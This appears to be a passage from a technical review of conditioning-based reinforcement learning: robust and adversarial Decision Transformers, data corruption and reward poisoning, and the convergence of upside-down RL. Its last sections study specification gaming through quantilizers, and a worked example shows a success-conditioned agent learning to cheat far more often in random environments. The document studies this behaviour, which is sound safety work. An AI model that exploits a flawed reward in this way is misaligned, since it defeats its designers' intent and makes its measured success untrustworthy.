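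Protecting against the worst case also sacrifices some reward. Iyengar simulated problems in which the planner must decide when to stop and collect a reward. At 95 percent confidence, the robust policy earned about 15 percent less than the ordinary one if the estimates were correct, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. Iyengar suggests the trade was so favorable because the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

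### From uncertain odds to opponents

Nilim and El Ghaoui describe a robust Markov decision process as a zero-sum game between a controller and nature, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Conversely, such a game can be treated as a robust Markov decision process if the opponent sees the agent's action before replying. Each possible reply produces its own probabilities for the next state, so the uncertainty set for an action has one member per reply, and the robust Bellman equation gives the best strategy.

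*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) applies this to robots whose movements an opponent can disturb. In one version, the opponent takes over with probability $\alpha$ and performs the worst possible action, like a sudden push. Tessler and colleagues prove that this version is a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular set, and that the agent never needs to randomize. In the other version, the robot performs a weighted average of the two sides' actions, $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$, as if a constant force were pushing it. The agent may then need to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors. In their experiments, training against an opponent also improved performance when nobody interfered.

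These methods search for a strategy by maximizing and minimizing returns. Worst-case planning combined with outcome conditioning requires only the worst-case returns, which can serve as labels for ordinary supervised learning.

### How ARDT computes its labels

Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (ARDT) was the first method to do this for Decision Transformer. Its label is the minimax return-to-go, which satisfies

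$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \min_{\bar a}\Big(r + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a')\big]\Big)$$

where $\bar a$ is the opponent's reply and $a'$ is the agent's next action. (The full version also takes the history of the episode into account.) The label assumes that the opponent does as much harm as possible and that the agent then makes the best of its position. Both the minimum and the maximum cover only moves that appear in the data.

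A network that learns from one recorded step at a time can't list every reply and pick the worst. ARDT therefore uses expectile regression, a variant of ordinary regression. Ordinary regression minimizes the squared error, so it predicts the average. Expectile regression multiplies the squared error by $\alpha$ when the prediction is too low and by $1-\alpha$ when it is too high. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the prediction is still the average. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, overestimates are penalized much more heavily than underestimates, so the prediction falls toward the lowest value in the data. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it rises toward the highest.

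ARDT normally sets $\alpha$ to 0.01. If the rival blocked one bridge trip in ten, this setting gives the bridge a soft minimum of about −8.6, compared with an average of 5.3 and a true minimum of −10. Training has five steps.

1. Train two networks to predict the observed returns-to-go. One takes the history, state and agent's action as input, and the other also takes the opponent's reply.
2. Update the network that includes the reply, using a soft maximum ($1-\alpha = 0.99$) over the agent's next actions.
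3. Update the other network, using a soft minimum ($\alpha = 0.01$) over the opponent's replies. Repeat steps 2 and 3 so that information about the end of the episode reaches the earlier steps.
4. Replace every return-to-go in the data with the second network's prediction.
5. Train an ordinary Decision Transformer on the relabeled data and give it a high target when it acts.

The opponent's moves help determine the labels, but the final policy doesn't take those moves as input. "Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer" argues that the states and rewards already reflect them.

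### Tests against stronger opponents

The first tests used three small games with 100,000 recorded episodes each, in which both players moved at random and every possible episode occurred. The test opponent played perfectly. In the simplest game, the agent chooses between two actions and the opponent replies. Both actions sometimes returned 6, the highest payoff. The first action had the higher average return against a random opponent, but its worst-case return was 0, compared with 1 for the second. ARDT chose the second action. ESPER failed because the first had the higher average. Decision Transformer failed when its target was 6 but achieved a return of 1 when its target was close to 1.

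Despite that success, the simpler method of training on observed returns and setting the target to the best return the agent can guarantee doesn't work in general. It fails in the second test, a version of the gambling game in which the opponent picks the payoffs. The best guaranteed return there is 1, but with that target, an exactly trained return-conditioned policy still takes the second gamble a third of the time. The opponent then makes every gamble lose, so the policy averages ⅓ × (−6) + ⅔ × 1 = −1.33. ARDT always took the sure option, and so did ESPER, because the sure option is also the best on average. Only ARDT found the best strategy in the third game, which had several stages.

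Connect Four is much harder, because no dataset covers more than a tiny part of the game. The data combined records of nearly random and nearly perfect play. In tests, the policies played opponents who chose the best move a fixed share of the time and moved at random otherwise. In the table, 1 means winning every game and −1 losing every game.

| How often the opponent chose the best move | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
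|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1 | −0.98 | −1 |

ARDT's lead was clearest against the 70 percent opponent. Against the 50 percent opponent, ARDT's lead over ESPER was smaller than the variation between ARDT's own training runs. ESPER had won almost every game in its original Connect Four test, where the opponent played the same way as in the data. Its results here show how much it depends on a familiar opponent.

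Every method lost almost every game to a perfect opponent. The agent always moved first, and the first player in Connect Four can force a win, so the best achievable worst-case return is 1. ARDT found the optimal strategy in the small games but was nowhere near optimal here. Poor coverage is a likely reason, because a perfect opponent punishes any move that gives away the win, and the agent must choose correctly in many positions that a million recorded moves don't include.

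The last tests used simulated robots under the constant-force interference that Tessler and colleagues defined. Each method was trained on data with a low, medium or high share of random behavior and tested against eight opponents. The table gives each method's return against the most harmful opponent, using the best target for that method.

| Robot and share of random data | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
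|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, low | 112 | 67 | **478** |
| Hopper, medium | 330 | 103 | **482** |
| Hopper, high | 299 | 63 | **332** |
| Walker, low | **430** | 381 | 406 |
| Walker, medium | 391 | 427 | **508** |
| Walker, high | 413 | **503** | 493 |
| Half-cheetah, low | 1,416 | **1,692** | 1,509 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 1,229 | **1,726** | 1,595 |
| Half-cheetah, high | 1,493 | 1,700 | **1,766** |

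ARDT came first in five cases, ESPER in three and Decision Transformer in one. Several of the gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs. The ranking also depends on whether the policies receive the opponent's past moves as input. When all of them did, each method came first in three of the nine cases. The episodes had 1,000 steps, too many for ARDT's training to carry worst-case information back to the start, so its labels were only partly worst-case returns. These results are weaker evidence for worst-case labels than the small games, where ARDT won for the reason the theory gives.

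### How luck gets back in

In all these games, the two players' moves fully determined what happened next. Many real problems involve both an opponent and chance, and the ARDT paper leaves this combination to future work. In the one small game of this kind that it does include, ARDT earned about 0.9, compared with 0.49 for Decision Transformer and 0.11 for ESPER. But *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* describes a game in which ARDT fails because of chance.

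The agent first chooses one of three actions. Actions 1 and 2 always return 8. After action 0, the opponent chooses between two replies. The first leads to a poor state with 90 percent probability and a rich state with 10 percent. The second always leads to the rich state. The agent then picks a payoff, and the best it can get is 5 in the poor state and 15 in the rich one.

A sensible opponent chooses the first reply, which makes action 0 worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The agent should therefore take the action worth 8. But ARDT gives action 0 a much higher label, so its policy takes action 0 when given a high target.

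The error comes from the soft maximum. ARDT's definition averages over the next state and takes the maximum only over the agent's next action, but training uses a single regression for both. The training examples differ in the state that chance produced and in the action the agent took there, and the regression moves toward the highest value whether it came from chance or from the action. With a true maximum, the first reply would be worth 15. For data from players who move at random, an exact fit at ARDT's usual setting gives action 0 a label of about 12. The method treats an outcome with a 10 percent chance as something the agent can choose, much like the control-as-inference agent that Levine described.

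The paper's own method, Conservative Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (CART), gives each source of variation its own operation:

$$\bar Q(s,a,\bar a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r + V(s')\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = \min_{\bar a} \bar Q(s,a,\bar a), \qquad V(s) = \max_{a} Q(s,a)$$

Ordinary regression learns $\bar Q$, which averages over chance. A soft minimum over replies gives $Q$, and a soft maximum over the agent's own actions gives $V$. In the example, $V$ is 5 in the poor state and 15 in the rich one. The two replies are worth 6 and 15, so action 0 gets the correct label of 6. The robust Bellman equation uses the same operations, with an uncertainty set in place of the opponent's replies.

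CART had the highest average worst-case return across five games, ahead of ARDT and Decision Transformer, but all five were small synthetic games with two or three stages, and the data included every possible episode. Its developers suggest simple forms of poker as a next step. Nobody yet knows whether three networks that learn from one another's estimates would stay accurate in a long game with incomplete data.

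### The worst case in the data

ARDT and CART protect the agent only against replies that appear in the records. If the rival never blocked the road, the road keeps its label of 4, even if blocking it would be easy.

Rare replies cause a similar problem, because a soft minimum still depends on how often each outcome occurs. If the rival blocked the bridge on only one trip in a thousand, ARDT's usual setting would give the bridge a label of about 5.5, and the robot would prefer the bridge to the road. A lower $\alpha$ would correct this but would base the label on very few examples.

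In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) determine what the data must contain for a method to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. With no opponent, a method can succeed if the data cover the best policy. In a zero-sum game, the data must cover the agent's equilibrium strategy against every possible reply, and every alternative strategy of the agent against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Cui and Du prove that this condition is sufficient and that no weaker condition is.

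Their proof uses a game with two actions and two replies. The numbers are the agent's rewards.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Action 2 | 0 or 1, never recorded | 0.75 |

If the missing reward is 0, the safe choice is action 1, which guarantees 0.25. If it is 1, the safe choice is action 2, which guarantees 0.75. No method can determine the missing reward from records of the other three combinations, however many there are.

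Worst-case labels from these data would be 0.25 for action 1 and 0.75 for action 2, so the agent would choose action 2. If the missing reward is 0, the opponent switches to the first reply and the agent gets nothing. The label favors action 2 because the data include only one of the replies to it. Worst-case relabeling can therefore be too optimistic about actions that have faced few replies, even though it is meant to be cautious.

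Cui and Du's algorithm instead makes pessimistic estimates where data are scarce. In this example, assuming the missing reward is 0 would lead the agent to choose action 1, which is safe in both games but gives up 0.5 if the missing reward is 1. ARDT omits this kind of pessimism because it adds a setting that is hard to tune.

Another way to avoid the tuning may be to replace explicit pessimism with a KL penalty, as *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) do. Chen and colleagues prove that with the penalty, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples, rather than the usual $1/\sqrt n$. Both methods still need the coverage that Cui and Du require.

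### When caution costs too much

Preparing for a perfect opponent is wasteful if the real one is weak or doesn't exist. Suppose the wind closes the bridge on one day in a hundred. The bridge's average return is then 6.83, but its true worst-case return is still −10. A robot that treats the wind as an adversary takes the road and gives up an average of 2.83 points per trip, about 40 percent of the bridge's average return.

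ARDT showed signs of this in Connect Four. Against an opponent who moved at random half the time, its performance improved as $\alpha$ decreased from 0.5, then fell when $\alpha$ became too small. At 0.01 the policy was too conservative, though it still outperformed Decision Transformer. One possible cause is that exact worst-case labels give every move in a lost position the same value, −1, even if one of them sets a trap that a weaker player would probably miss.

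ARDT did little or no worse than Decision Transformer in the other tests. It scored 747 to Decision Transformer's 809 on the Hopper data with the most random behavior and no adversary, but that gap is well within the variation between runs. In the multi-stage game, ARDT matched Decision Transformer even when the opponent made a random move 20 percent of the time.

The setting $\alpha$ lets a developer choose a point between the average and the worst case, but the best choice depends on how strong the opponent will be, which the data don't show. The meaning of a given value, such as $\alpha = 0.01$, also changes with how often each reply appears in the data. An uncertainty set makes the assumption about the opponent easier to examine. For example, if a planner allows for bridge closures on up to 20 percent of days, other people can check whether that limit is reasonable.

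### When someone has altered the records

An adversary can also tamper with the training data. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) altered 30 percent of the data for simulated walking, kitchen and hand-manipulation tasks, changing the states, actions or rewards in separate tests. Some changes were random noise, and others came from an attacker that used a value function to find the most damaging ones. The table shows average scores, where 100 is roughly expert level.

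| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Robust Implicit Q-Learning | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 57.8 | 54.3 |

Decision Transformer has no special protection against corrupted data, but it did better than the value-based methods, including one designed for such data. Xu and colleagues credit its use of supervised learning on sequences. In value-based methods, bootstrapping can spread the effect of a false record to many other states. But the datasets were also very small, with as little as 1 percent of the original episodes for the hand tasks. Conservative Q-Learning scored about zero on those tasks whatever was corrupted, which suggests that lack of data caused much of its failure.

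Robust Decision Transformer, which Xu and colleagues designed, adds three protections. During training, it randomly drops parts of the network's internal representation of each input so that the policy doesn't rely too heavily on any one feature. It gives less weight to actions and rewards that the model predicts badly, since these are more likely to be false. It also replaces the worst-predicted ones with the model's predictions, then recalculates the returns. The gain was largest when an attacker had altered the actions, with the average score rising from 22 to 45. The trained policy also coped well with noisy observations while acting, whereas ordinary Decision Transformer's performance dropped sharply.

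These protections may conflict with worst-case labels. A rare and harmful reply from an opponent can look like a false record, so a method that corrects surprising rewards could erase the evidence that the bridge is dangerous. Worst-case labels, however, give bad outcomes extra weight whether or not they happened. If an attacker changes the recorded return of one road trip in a hundred to −10, the road's average return falls only from 4 to 3.86, but ARDT's soft minimum falls to −3. An attacker could use this to steer the robot away from its safest route.

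Later work has taken several approaches to corrupted data. *ADG* (2025) repairs the dataset with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, before any other method trains on it. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) leaves the data unchanged and searches for network parameters whose training loss stays low under small changes to them. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a transformer alongside a population of attackers that falsify its rewards. The transformer learns from correct action labels to predict the best action given the corrupted records, so it doesn't condition on a return, which the attackers could have falsified.

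## Whether repeated self-training closes the gap

One round of conditioning often achieves only part of the possible improvement. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example with a good and a bad action, it raised the success rate from 18 to 50 percent, although always choosing the good action would give 90. An obvious remedy is to collect attempts from the new policy, train on them, and repeat, as upside-down reinforcement learning (UDRL) does.

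Whether repeated training can make a policy worse depends on how it treats attempts that miss their goal, and two proofs cover different cases. Russo's guarantee is that each round of success conditioning either improves the policy or leaves it unchanged. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, prove that a round of UDRL can make an optimal policy worse, even with unlimited data and a model that fits them exactly.

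### Many rounds with one goal

Russo's theorem covers the case where success means the same thing in every round and all of a round's data come from the policy being replaced. In a problem with a single decision, the actions' success rates never change, so each round multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by the same factor, the ratio of their success rates.

In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, the good action succeeds nine times as often as the bad one. The odds of choosing the good action start at 1 to 9 and rise with each round of self-training, first to 1 to 1, then 9 to 1, then 81 to 1. After the third round, the policy succeeds 89 percent of the time. The agent nearly closes the gap by collecting new data, although no target or amount of old data could close it.

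Progress is much slower in the two-armed bandit, where the arms succeed 50.5 and 49.5 percent of the time. The odds of choosing the better arm grow by a factor of 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, per round. Starting from even odds, the number of rounds needed to choose it 99 percent of the time is

$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(0.505/0.495)} \approx 230$$

These figures assume that each round measures the success rates exactly. Suppose instead that each round trains on only 100 successful pulls and copies the share of each arm among them. That share varies by about 5 percentage points by chance, ten times the half point that conditioning adds in the first round. An arm that is missing from one batch is never pulled again. By a rough calculation, 12 percent of such runs would end up pulling only the worse arm. With 1,000 successes per round, this would almost never happen.

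Russo warns that success conditioning has no forced exploration and could stall if it collapses onto a poor policy. Brun and Sun prove that repeated success conditioning converges to the best available policy, but only for the exact version, without sampling error. Russo suggests adding exploration during data collection to keep neglected actions in the records.

### Retraining on relabeled attempts

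A UDRL agent receives many different commands. In the version that Štrupl and colleagues analyze, a command names a goal $g$ and a number of steps $h$ in which to reach it. Training ignores the command the agent was following. It takes each stretch of an attempt and labels it with the place where it ended and the number of steps it took. The next policy copies the first actions of the stretches that carry the right label. By Bayes' rule,

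$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s,h,g) = \frac{\pi_n^{\text{pool}}(a \mid s,h)\; Q_n^{\text{pool}}(s,h,a;g)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_n^{\text{pool}}(a' \mid s,h)\; Q_n^{\text{pool}}(s,h,a';g)}$$

Among all recorded stretches of length $h$ that start in state $s$, $\pi_n^{\text{pool}}$ is the share that begin with action $a$, regardless of the agent's goal. $Q_n^{\text{pool}}$ is the share of the stretches beginning with $a$ that end at $g$. The formula is the same as for success conditioning, except that the pooled policy replaces the behavior policy.

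The counterexample has one step, two actions and two goals. A dispatcher sends the delivery robot to the left or right door of a building, each half the time. The floor is slippery, so the robot reaches the door it steers toward with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise slides to the other one. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the best policy is to steer toward the requested door, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. A robot that already does this would, on average, produce the following results in 100 trips.

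| Command | Steering | Ended at the left door | Ended at the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door, 50 trips | Always left | 30 | 20 |
| Right door, 50 trips | Always right | 20 | 30 |

Of the 50 trips that ended at the left door, 20 were accidents in which the robot was steering right. Training treats them as demonstrations of how to reach the left door. The retrained robot therefore steers left on only 60 percent of the trips when it should go left, and makes the same mistake in reverse for the right door. Its success rate is

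$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

Further rounds don't change the policy, because the robot still steers each way half the time overall and the formula gives the same result. Štrupl and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10,000 attempts per round. When the robot started with the optimal policy, its performance fell in the first round and then stayed level, apart from sampling noise. A robot that starts by steering at random improves from 50 to 52 percent and then stays at that same level. So "diverge" in the paper's title means that the method fails to reach the optimum, not that performance keeps falling.

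### What the new policy improves on

Russo's theorem compares the new policy with the pooled policy, which describes the data as a whole. For the left door, the data are all 100 trips, and the robot steered left on half of them. The pooled policy reaches the left door 50 percent of the time. Conditioning raises that to 52 percent, a relative gain of 0.04.

The action-influence should equal this gain. Steering left reaches the left door with probability 0.6 and steering right with probability 0.4, so each differs from the average of 0.5 by 0.1:

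$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^2 + \tfrac12\left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^2 = 0.04$$

The identity holds exactly, even though the robot got worse. The policy in use had succeeded 60 percent of the time because it responded to the command. Pooling the trips discards information about the command, and one round of conditioning recovers only part of it.

The loss depends on how slippery the floor is. In general, retraining lowers the best robot's success rate from $\alpha$ to $\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$.

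| Chance of reaching the intended door | Success of the best policy | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The loss is largest at 0.75. Steering matters less on a slipperier floor, so there is less skill to lose, and accidents are rarer on a less slippery one, so fewer false demonstrations enter the data.

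Štrupl and colleagues prove that the problem is much wider than this example. If, in some state with one step left, two goals require different actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal, UDRL's policies can't converge to an optimal one. In the robot example, steering left is 1.5 times as likely to reach the left door as steering right, so conditioning on the left door multiplies the pooled odds of steering left by 1.5. For the robot to steer left 99 percent of the time on that command, the pooled odds would have to be at least 66 to 1 in favor of left. The command for the right door would require odds of at least 66 to 1 in favor of right, and the same pool can't meet both requirements. If each action always had the same result, the wrong action would never reach the goal, and conditioning would remove it whatever the pooled odds were.

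The result was surprising because Ghosh and colleagues had proved that, in a simplified form of UDRL with a fixed number of steps, training raises a lower bound on the agent's true performance. But performance can fall while the bound rises. The bound contains the average log-probability that the policy assigns to the relabeled actions. The optimal robot assigns zero probability to the steering in its 40 accidental trips, so its bound is minus infinity. Retraining makes the bound finite even though the success rate drops by 8 points.

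### Keeping only the attempts that obeyed

A small change to the training data removes the conflict. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, consider training only on attempts that reached the goal the agent was aiming for, in the number of steps it was given. The update then becomes

$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s,h,g) \propto \pi_n(a \mid s,h,g)\; Q_n(s,h,g,a)$$

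which uses the policy for that particular command instead of the pool. This is an older method called reward-weighted regression, and an earlier proof shows that it converges to an optimal policy in random environments too. It is also success conditioning applied separately to each command, so Russo's guarantee protects the policy in use.

Of the robot's 100 trips, this rule keeps the 60 that reached the commanded door, 30 for each door. The robot steered correctly on all 60, so training on them preserves the optimal policy. If the robot begins by steering at random, its odds of steering correctly grow by a factor of 1.5 per round and pass 99 to 1 after 12 rounds. With relabeling, the odds would stay at 1.5 to 1.

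The rule wastes data. It discards 40 of the 100 trips here, and an untrained agent with a thousand possible goals would have to discard almost everything. Relabeling avoids this waste, but in a random environment some of the relabeled examples are misleading, and collecting more attempts does not reduce their proportion.

How the agent chooses its targets can make this better or worse. Srivastava and colleagues' version of UDRL takes its targets from the best episodes so far. If the only returns are 0 and 1 and every training segment runs to the end of its episode, successful episodes in which the agent was aiming for 1 gradually fill the memory. Štrupl and colleagues point out that the method then becomes reward-weighted regression and converges.

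They also describe the opposite case, in which high returns are hard to get even with the best actions, moderate returns are easy, and trying for a high return can end in a very low one. The gambling game is an example, because an agent that aims for its best return always takes the first gamble. If the next round trains only on these new attempts, the data no longer includes the sure option, and the agent can't rediscover it.

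### Refreshing the data at every step

Each round so far has trained the model until it fits its data. But training consists of many small adjustments to the model's parameters, called gradient steps, and a developer can collect new attempts after any number of them. Russo proves that if the agent makes new attempts after every gradient step, success conditioning becomes REINFORCE, a standard reward-maximizing method that adjusts the policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

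Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $\rho(\theta)$ for its success rate. The current parameters, $\theta_0$, produced the data, and $\ell(\theta)$ is the imitation loss on the successful episodes. Then

$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0} = \frac{1}{\rho(\theta_0)}\, \nabla_\theta\, \rho(\theta)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0}$$

The left side is the direction that makes the successful episodes more likely, and the right side is the direction that increases the success rate fastest.

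1. The left side is the average, over successful episodes, of the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken.
2. An average over successes equals an average over all episodes in which failures have weight 0 and successes have weight $1/\rho$.
3. The average over all episodes of success (1 or 0) times that gradient is the gradient of the success rate. This is the standard identity behind REINFORCE.

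We can check this with the bandit. Let $\theta$ be the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better arm, starting at even odds. The derivative of the success rate with respect to $\theta$ is then 0.01 × ½ × ½ = 0.0025, and dividing by the success rate of 0.5 gives 0.005. On the imitation side, the better arm makes up 50.5 percent of the successes and 50 percent of the policy's choices, a difference that is also 0.005.

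The factor $1/\rho$ changes only the step size, which the developer chooses anyway. The methods begin to differ at the second step on the same data. REINFORCE needs new attempts by the updated policy, or a correction for using old ones. Success conditioning keeps training toward the same target, the success-conditioned version of the policy that made the attempts. Russo regards this as a practical advantage because attempts often take far more resources than extra training steps, and old successes remain exactly the right data for that target.

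Repeated self-training brings conditioning closer to reward maximization, because the limits on how far the policy can move apply to each round separately. If the policy succeeds half the time, an action that always counts as a success, whether it truly succeeds or the label is flawed, could double in probability each round and go from once in a million attempts to common in about 20 rounds.

### When chance is rare

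Štrupl and colleagues' counterexample uses a highly random environment, while many environments where UDRL works well have little randomness. The 2025 paper covers the cases in between. It also covers Online Decision Transformer, introduced by Zheng, Zhang and Grover in 2022, which extends Decision Transformer by continuing to train the model on its own attempts, with a loss term that keeps its actions varied.

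In a deterministic environment, one exact round of UDRL is enough to reach every attainable goal if the starting policy sometimes tries every action. Štrupl and colleagues prove that performance stays close to optimal when the environment is nearly deterministic. For any number of rounds and any tolerance, there is a level of randomness below which the policy's success rate is within that tolerance of the best possible. This result does not establish how quickly that level shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

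For unlimited rounds, they give explicit bounds in two special cases. In the first, the agent's starting situations and commands include every relevant combination of state, goal and remaining steps. In the second, every relevant situation has a single best action. The robot on the slippery floor fits the second case, but the bound applies only if it slides to the wrong door less than about 10 percent of the time. If it slides 1 percent of the time, the bound guarantees that it will eventually steer correctly at least 97.9 percent of the time, close to the true figure of 99 percent.

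The bound weakens quickly as episodes get longer. With ten steps, one starting state and two equally common goals, it requires that actions go astray less than about once in 58,000 times. Real agents may do well with far more randomness than that, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Outside the nearly deterministic range, UDRL can also be unstable. Štrupl and colleagues construct a random environment in which some transitions are impossible, and show that an arbitrarily small change in its probabilities can make the agent's success rate jump after two rounds. This can't happen in the first round, because the data come from a starting policy that doesn't depend on the environment, but by the second round the policy collecting the data does depend on it. Near a deterministic environment, the policy can still jump, but only between actions that are almost equally good, so performance hardly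 changes. If every transition has some chance of occurring, neither the policy nor its performance jumps. A small error in a training simulator may therefore have a large effect in some environments.

The experiments use very small environments. One, a random walk among three positions, was tested with different amounts of randomness and different starting policies. Repeated rounds of self-training improved performance when there was little randomness and reduced it when there was a lot. In one setting, where up to one move in eight could go wrong, performance rose sharply at first and then slowly declined. Across the settings, performance generally peaked between the first and third rounds. This suggests that developers should test the agent after each round and stop when it gets worse.

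The first Online Decision Transformer experiment ran for 100 rounds in a small grid world with walls, one goal and a single best route. It tracked the lowest probability that the policy gave to the best action in any relevant situation, and compared the value after 100 rounds with the theoretical bound for different starting policies and increasingly random moves. The second experiment used a grid world with several equally good routes, so the bound for a single best action did not apply. It tested a regularized version in which 10 percent of the policy's choices were uniformly random. These experiments illustrate the theory, but they provide little evidence about how a large Online Decision Transformer would perform in a complex random environment.

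Regularization makes the mathematics simpler, because an agent that sometimes acts at random never stops visiting any situation it can reach. With it, Štrupl and colleagues prove stability near every deterministic environment, without the special requirements. Their version mixes each new policy with random choice:

$$\pi_{n+1} = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{n+1}^{\text{UDRL}} + \frac{\epsilon}{\text{number of actions}}$$

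Choosing a random action with probability $\epsilon$ approximates Online Decision Transformer, which encourages variety through its loss. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this makes the agent take the wrong action 5 percent of the time, even in a deterministic environment. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes these mistakes rarer, but the guarantee then requires an environment even closer to deterministic.

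Regularization does not fix the counterexample either. On the slippery floor at $\alpha = 0.6$, the regularized robot steers toward the requested door 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 59 percent of the time, and its success rate falls from 52 to 51.8 percent. The pool still contains the accidental trips, and the robot now adds random steering to the errors it learned from them.

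## Whether conditioning escapes the pressure to exploit a flawed reward

Supporters of conditioning expect a conditioned policy to exploit a flawed reward only about as often as the episodes it imitates did. The quantilizer, the kind of agent Marks preferred, has an exact version of this limit. Success conditioning stays within the same limit in a deterministic environment but can exceed it by a large factor in a random one.

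### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$, with common actions more likely than rare ones. With that base, it imitates people at $q = 1$ and, as $q$ approaches 0, becomes a maximizer limited to actions that people sometimes take.

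Choosing from the top tenth makes each action there ten times as likely as before. In general, if $D(a)$ is an action's base probability and $c(a)$ is any harm that the utility function leaves out, the quantilizer $Q_q$ satisfies

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

Suppose one recorded trip in 1,000 forces a pedestrian to jump aside. A delivery robot that picks at random from the fastest tenth of trips will do the same on at most one trip in 100 on average, even if the dangerous trips are the fastest of all. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), this method, called quantilizing, is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way, but quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

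In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when the bound guarantees good performance. Suppose true performance is the proxy reward plus a hidden term the designer left out. If the hidden term is never positive and averages $-k$ over the demonstrations, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its proxy reward minus $k/q$. In that case, some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy. If the hidden term can be positive or negative without limit, large hidden benefits in some demonstrations can offset large hidden harms in others, and only plain imitation has a guarantee.

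A developer can build a quantilizer by conditioning a generative model on a high-ranking result. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this gains little, because a smaller $q$ makes the agent more capable and weakens the bound by the same factor. A commenter on that post thought an unsafe base distribution was the greater danger.

Best-of-n selection, in which a model produces $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score, has a similar bound. An answer must be among the $n$ samples to be returned, so selection can multiply its probability by at most $n$. The bound loosens as $n$ grows, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites several studies in which larger samples worsened the exploitation of scoring errors.

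### Why the bound holds without chance

Success conditioning multiplies each action's probability by $Q(s,a)/V(s)$. In a deterministic environment, an action leads to one fixed next state, so the chance of success after the action equals the chance of success from that state: $Q(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1})$. Over a successful episode of $T$ actions, the ratios multiply to

$$\frac{V(s_2)}{V(s_1)} \times \frac{V(s_3)}{V(s_2)} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{V(s_T)} = \frac{1}{V(s_1)}$$

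because each numerator cancels the next denominator. If the old policy's chance of success is 10 percent at the start, 20 percent after one action, 50 percent after two and 100 percent after three, the ratios are 2, 2.5 and 2, which multiply to 10.

Every successful episode therefore becomes $1/P(\text{success})$ times as likely, and every failed one gets probability zero. The conditioned policy is a quantilizer over whole episodes, with $q$ equal to the old success rate. If the old policy succeeded half the time, conditioning can at most double the frequency of any harmful behavior, however well that behavior scores. When episodes start in different states, the bound applies to each starting state separately, using the success rate from that state.

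### How chance breaks it

In a random environment, an action may lead to a state worse than average for that action. Each time this happens, $V(s_{t+1})$ is smaller than $Q(s_t,a_t)$, so the two don't cancel and a factor greater than 1 remains. The product can therefore exceed $1/P(\text{success})$.

The following example is calculated from the definitions, not taken from an experiment. Suppose an episode succeeds without cheating with probability 0.9. Otherwise the agent gets a bad draw and can succeed only by cheating. The old policy cheats after 1 percent of bad draws.

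| | Old policy | Its successful episodes | Policy trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a bad draw | 10% | 0.11% | 10% |
| Cheating after a bad draw | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Episodes with cheating | 0.1% | 0.11% | 10% |
| Episodes that succeed | 90.1% | 100% | 100% |

Selecting the successful episodes barely changes the frequency of cheating, which rises from 0.001 to 0.001/0.901, or about 0.0011, as the quantilizer bound allows. Few of those episodes contain bad draws, but imitating them doesn't change the odds of a bad draw, so the trained policy still gets one in every ten episodes. In the training data, every success after a bad draw involved cheating, so the policy cheats whenever it gets a bad draw. This makes cheating a hundred times as common as it was under the old policy.

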